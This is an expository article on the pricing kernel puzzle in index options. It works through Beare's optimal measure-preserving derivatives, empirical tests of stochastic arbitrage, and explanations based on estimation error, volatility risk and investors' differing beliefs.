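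A kernel that rises anywhere gives law-invariant investors a reason not to hold the index. Suppose the index is equally likely to end at 90, 100 or 110, and the kernel is 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 at these levels. The index costs (108 + 80 + 110)/3 = 99.33. A derivative that pays 90, 110 and 100 in those three cases has the same distribution but costs (108 + 88 + 100)/3 = 98.67. An investor with increasing law-invariant preferences would buy the derivative and keep the 0.67 difference. But investors cannot all do this, because together they have to hold the index.

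### Beare's derivative

Dybvig's 1988 work implied that such a derivative exists whenever the kernel rises somewhere. In 2011, Brendan Beare found the cheapest one by applying the general formula for a cost-efficient payoff, F⁻¹(1 − F_ξ(ξ)), to the index's distribution F. Beare called it the optimal measure preserving derivative because it rearranges the index's payoffs without changing their probabilities. If the kernel falls throughout, the formula gives the index itself.

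Beare (2023), in *Optimal measure preserving derivatives revisited*, examines a condition behind this result called adequacy, which requires the distribution of the index either to be atomless or to consist of finitely many equally likely values. Suppose that the index pays 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3, and that the kernel rises from 0.6 in the first case to 1.2 in the second. The index then costs 1.80. Because the two probabilities differ, no other derivative on the index has the same distribution, and no cheaper one first-order dominates it. A sure payment of 5/3, the mean of the index, costs 1.67. A risk-averse investor would prefer this payment, but a law-invariant investor who likes risk might keep the index.

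Beare proves that, even without adequacy, the kernel rises somewhere if and only if some cheaper payoff second-order dominates the index. Everyone who is risk-averse and prefers more money would find that payoff at least as good as the index. With adequacy, the cheapest such payoff can have exactly the index's distribution, so this comparison no longer requires risk aversion.

The condition matters less when the index can take many values. Beare uses the probabilities and option prices that Jackwerth estimated for 15 April 1992, when the kernel rose near the middle of the range of returns. With five possible index values, the cheapest derivative that first-order dominates the index is the index itself. With 20 values, the cheapest such derivative closely resembles the one for the continuous distribution, even though the values are not equally likely.

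### Tests after trading costs

An actual investor can buy only the listed options, in limited quantities, and has to pay the spread between buying and selling prices. Beare, Seo and Zheng (2022), in *Stochastic arbitrage with market index options*, account for these constraints. For one day in each of the 215 months from January 2004 to November 2021, they look for a set of one-month options that brings in money up front and, when added to a holding of the S&P 500 index, produces a payoff that dominates the index alone.

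The table shows the share of months in which they found a set that brought in at least 0.1% of the investment.

| Assumed returns | Size of investment | Second-order dominance | First-order dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | about $190,000 | 68.4% | 42.8% |
| Symmetric | about $190 million | 33.5% | 13.0% |
| Skewed | about $190,000 | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Skewed | about $190 million | 5.1% | 0.5% |

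Assuming symmetric returns (a normal distribution for the logarithm of the index) produces many apparent opportunities, most of them illusory. For the smaller investment and second-order dominance, the model typically predicted an average return of 14.8% a year above the interest rate. The investor would have earned 2.2%, compared with 10.1% from the index alone. Small gains in the index were more frequent than the symmetric distribution implied, and the chosen options tended to lose money after such gains. With a skewed distribution that allows for this, few opportunities remain, and using even those reduced the average return to 8.7%.

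This is good evidence against easy profits, but it does not establish the kernel's shape. Beare and colleagues chose the skewed distribution to resemble returns from the same years, which an investor in 2004 could not have done. The count also depends on the assumed return on shares. If shares earn 4% a year more than money in the bank, rather than 6%, the 13.5% in the table becomes 27.9%. The study also uses only strikes from 10% below the index to 5% above it, which leaves out the large rises where many estimated kernels turn upwards.

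Arvanitis and Post (2021) reported significant opportunities in one-month S&P 500 options. *Updating Density Estimates using Conditional Information Projection*, a later study of these options by Arvanitis, McGee and Post, covers 321 months between 1996 and 2023. They start from a forecast of the return distribution and change it as little as possible until the prices of selected options fit a falling pricing kernel. Lognormal forecasts needed a change in 96% of the months, and forecasts shaped like past returns needed one in 61%.

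A suitable change to the forecasts existed in every month but one. This alone proves little, because an observer can always use the state prices as probabilities, which makes the kernel flat. Without independent evidence about the probabilities, option prices therefore cannot establish that the kernel rises. The changed forecasts also predicted later returns significantly better than the original ones. This is more informative, since it suggests that a falling kernel is at least roughly right for the selected options.

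After bid–ask spreads, option portfolios chosen with the changed forecasts beat the index by only tenths of a percentage point a year. Arvanitis and colleagues consider the evidence on the whole options market's efficiency inconclusive, partly because an investor's own trades might move prices enough to remove the gain.

### Probabilities from the wrong month

Estimation error can make a falling kernel appear to rise. Past returns come from calm and turbulent periods, whereas option prices reflect investors' current expectations. Suppose calm and turbulent months are equally common, and the true kernel is 1.2 if the index falls, 1.0 if it does not change and 0.8 if it rises. A researcher who ignores the difference between the months uses average probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% for these three outcomes.

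| | Fall | No change | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in a calm month | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| State price in a calm month | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Estimated kernel in a calm month | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Probability in a turbulent month | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| State price in a turbulent month | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Estimated kernel in a turbulent month | 1.80 | 0.67 | 1.20 |

The estimate has a hump in calm months and a U shape in turbulent ones, although the true kernel falls in both. Sen notes that a 2018 study found a falling kernel once it treated the available information consistently. Even with the right method, a small sample can make a falling curve seem to rise, so Sen argues for formal statistical tests instead of judging by the estimate's shape.

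But better information does not always remove the puzzle. Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth use only forward-looking information and generally still find a U-shaped kernel, though the evidence is weaker at longer horizons. In *Tradable Recovery*, Luzzi, Schneider and Sen (2025) estimate the kernel from portfolios that investors could trade. They also find departures from the standard shape, concentrated in particular ranges of returns and stronger at short maturities. Most studies average the kernel over time, and Kim, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, points out that relatively little is known about its shape under particular market conditions.

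### Risks that the index leaves out

The kernel can also rise with the index when the probabilities are right, if investors care about a risk other than the level of the index. Suppose that the probabilities are the same as in the table, but nobody knows in advance whether next month will be calm or turbulent. The kernel is now 1.1 after a fall, 1.0 after no change and 0.9 after a rise, multiplied by 0.7 in a calm month or 1.3 in a turbulent one. Large moves in either direction occur mostly in turbulent months, when investors value an extra dollar more. Three quarters of all rises occur in turbulent months, so the average kernel after a rise is 0.9 × (¼ × 0.7 + ¾ × 1.3) = 1.04. It is 0.90 after no change and 1.27 after a fall. The average kernel is therefore U-shaped in the index, although within each kind of month the kernel falls as the index rises.

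Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2026), in *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices*, find a pricing kernel with a hump slightly below the current index level and a clearer W shape at longer maturities. They show that randomly changing volatility can produce the hump even if the reward for each unit of market risk is constant. The expected share returns implied by their kernel also predicted later returns better than existing benchmarks did. Estimation error alone would be unlikely to produce this improvement, but the improvement does not confirm every bend in the curve.

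This explanation is compatible with law invariance. If turbulence also reduces the value of people's jobs and businesses, their total wealth is lower in a turbulent month than in a calm one with the same index level. Beare's derivative copies the distribution of the index, but not how the index moves with this other wealth, so an investor who replaced the index with the derivative could have a worse distribution of total wealth, as the owner of the house would with the contract that pays when there is no fire.

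Yamashita (2026), in *Pricing Kernel Monotonicity and the Conservativeness of Risk-Neutral Forecasts*, gives a condition that rules out this problem. In a standard model with a risk-averse representative investor, the kernel falls with the index if a higher index always goes with a better distribution of total consumption, in the sense of first-order dominance. A positive correlation between the two is not enough. The condition also helps explain why a rising kernel is less surprising elsewhere. A high oil price, for instance, need not accompany prosperity. Yamashita lists studies that find irregularly shaped kernels for crude oil, bonds, inflation and currencies.

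### Disagreement and need

Investors may also disagree about the probabilities. Suppose that two equally wealthy investors with logarithmic utility own the whole index in the three-state market. The pessimist assigns probabilities of 47%, 27% and 26% to the index ending at 90, 100 and 110, while the optimist assigns 26%, 27% and 47%. All three levels are in fact equally likely.

| Index ends at | Pessimist receives | Optimist receives | Kernel |
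|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 58 | 32 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 110 | 39 | 71 | 0.99 |

The kernel is almost the same as in the earlier example. Each investor's preferences are law-invariant with respect to their own beliefs, and under those beliefs neither can get the same distribution more cheaply. The kernel rises between 100 and 110 only when an observer calculates it with the true probabilities. Disagreement alone would not make the kernel rise in this example. The investors must also, on average, overestimate the chance of a large move. If their beliefs averaged to one third for each level, the kernel would be proportional to one divided by the index and would fall as the index rises.

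As in the coin market, different needs can produce exactly the same choices as different beliefs. The pessimist may need money more after a fall, and the optimist after a rise, perhaps because house prices then increase. Bernard and colleagues mention state-dependent preferences as one proposed explanation of the puzzle. They acknowledge that the falling kernel in their own model does not fit a market full of such investors, so they study one small investor whose needs do not affect prices.

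Researchers can test some of these explanations against each other. To check for mismatched probabilities, they can compare only dates with similar expected volatility. Zhaogang Song and Dacheng Xiu did this in 2016 and found that the kernel fell as the index rose, at both high and low expected volatility, although it was U-shaped when they combined all the dates. To test for omitted volatility risk, researchers can also use the prices of options on volatility, which show how much investors pay for money in turbulent months. But these options and index options trade separately, so their prices do not fully reveal the value of a payoff that depends on both the index and volatility.

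Researchers still cannot separate investors' beliefs from their needs using prices and trades alone. Asking investors for their probabilities in a survey would help only if they answered with the beliefs they trade on.
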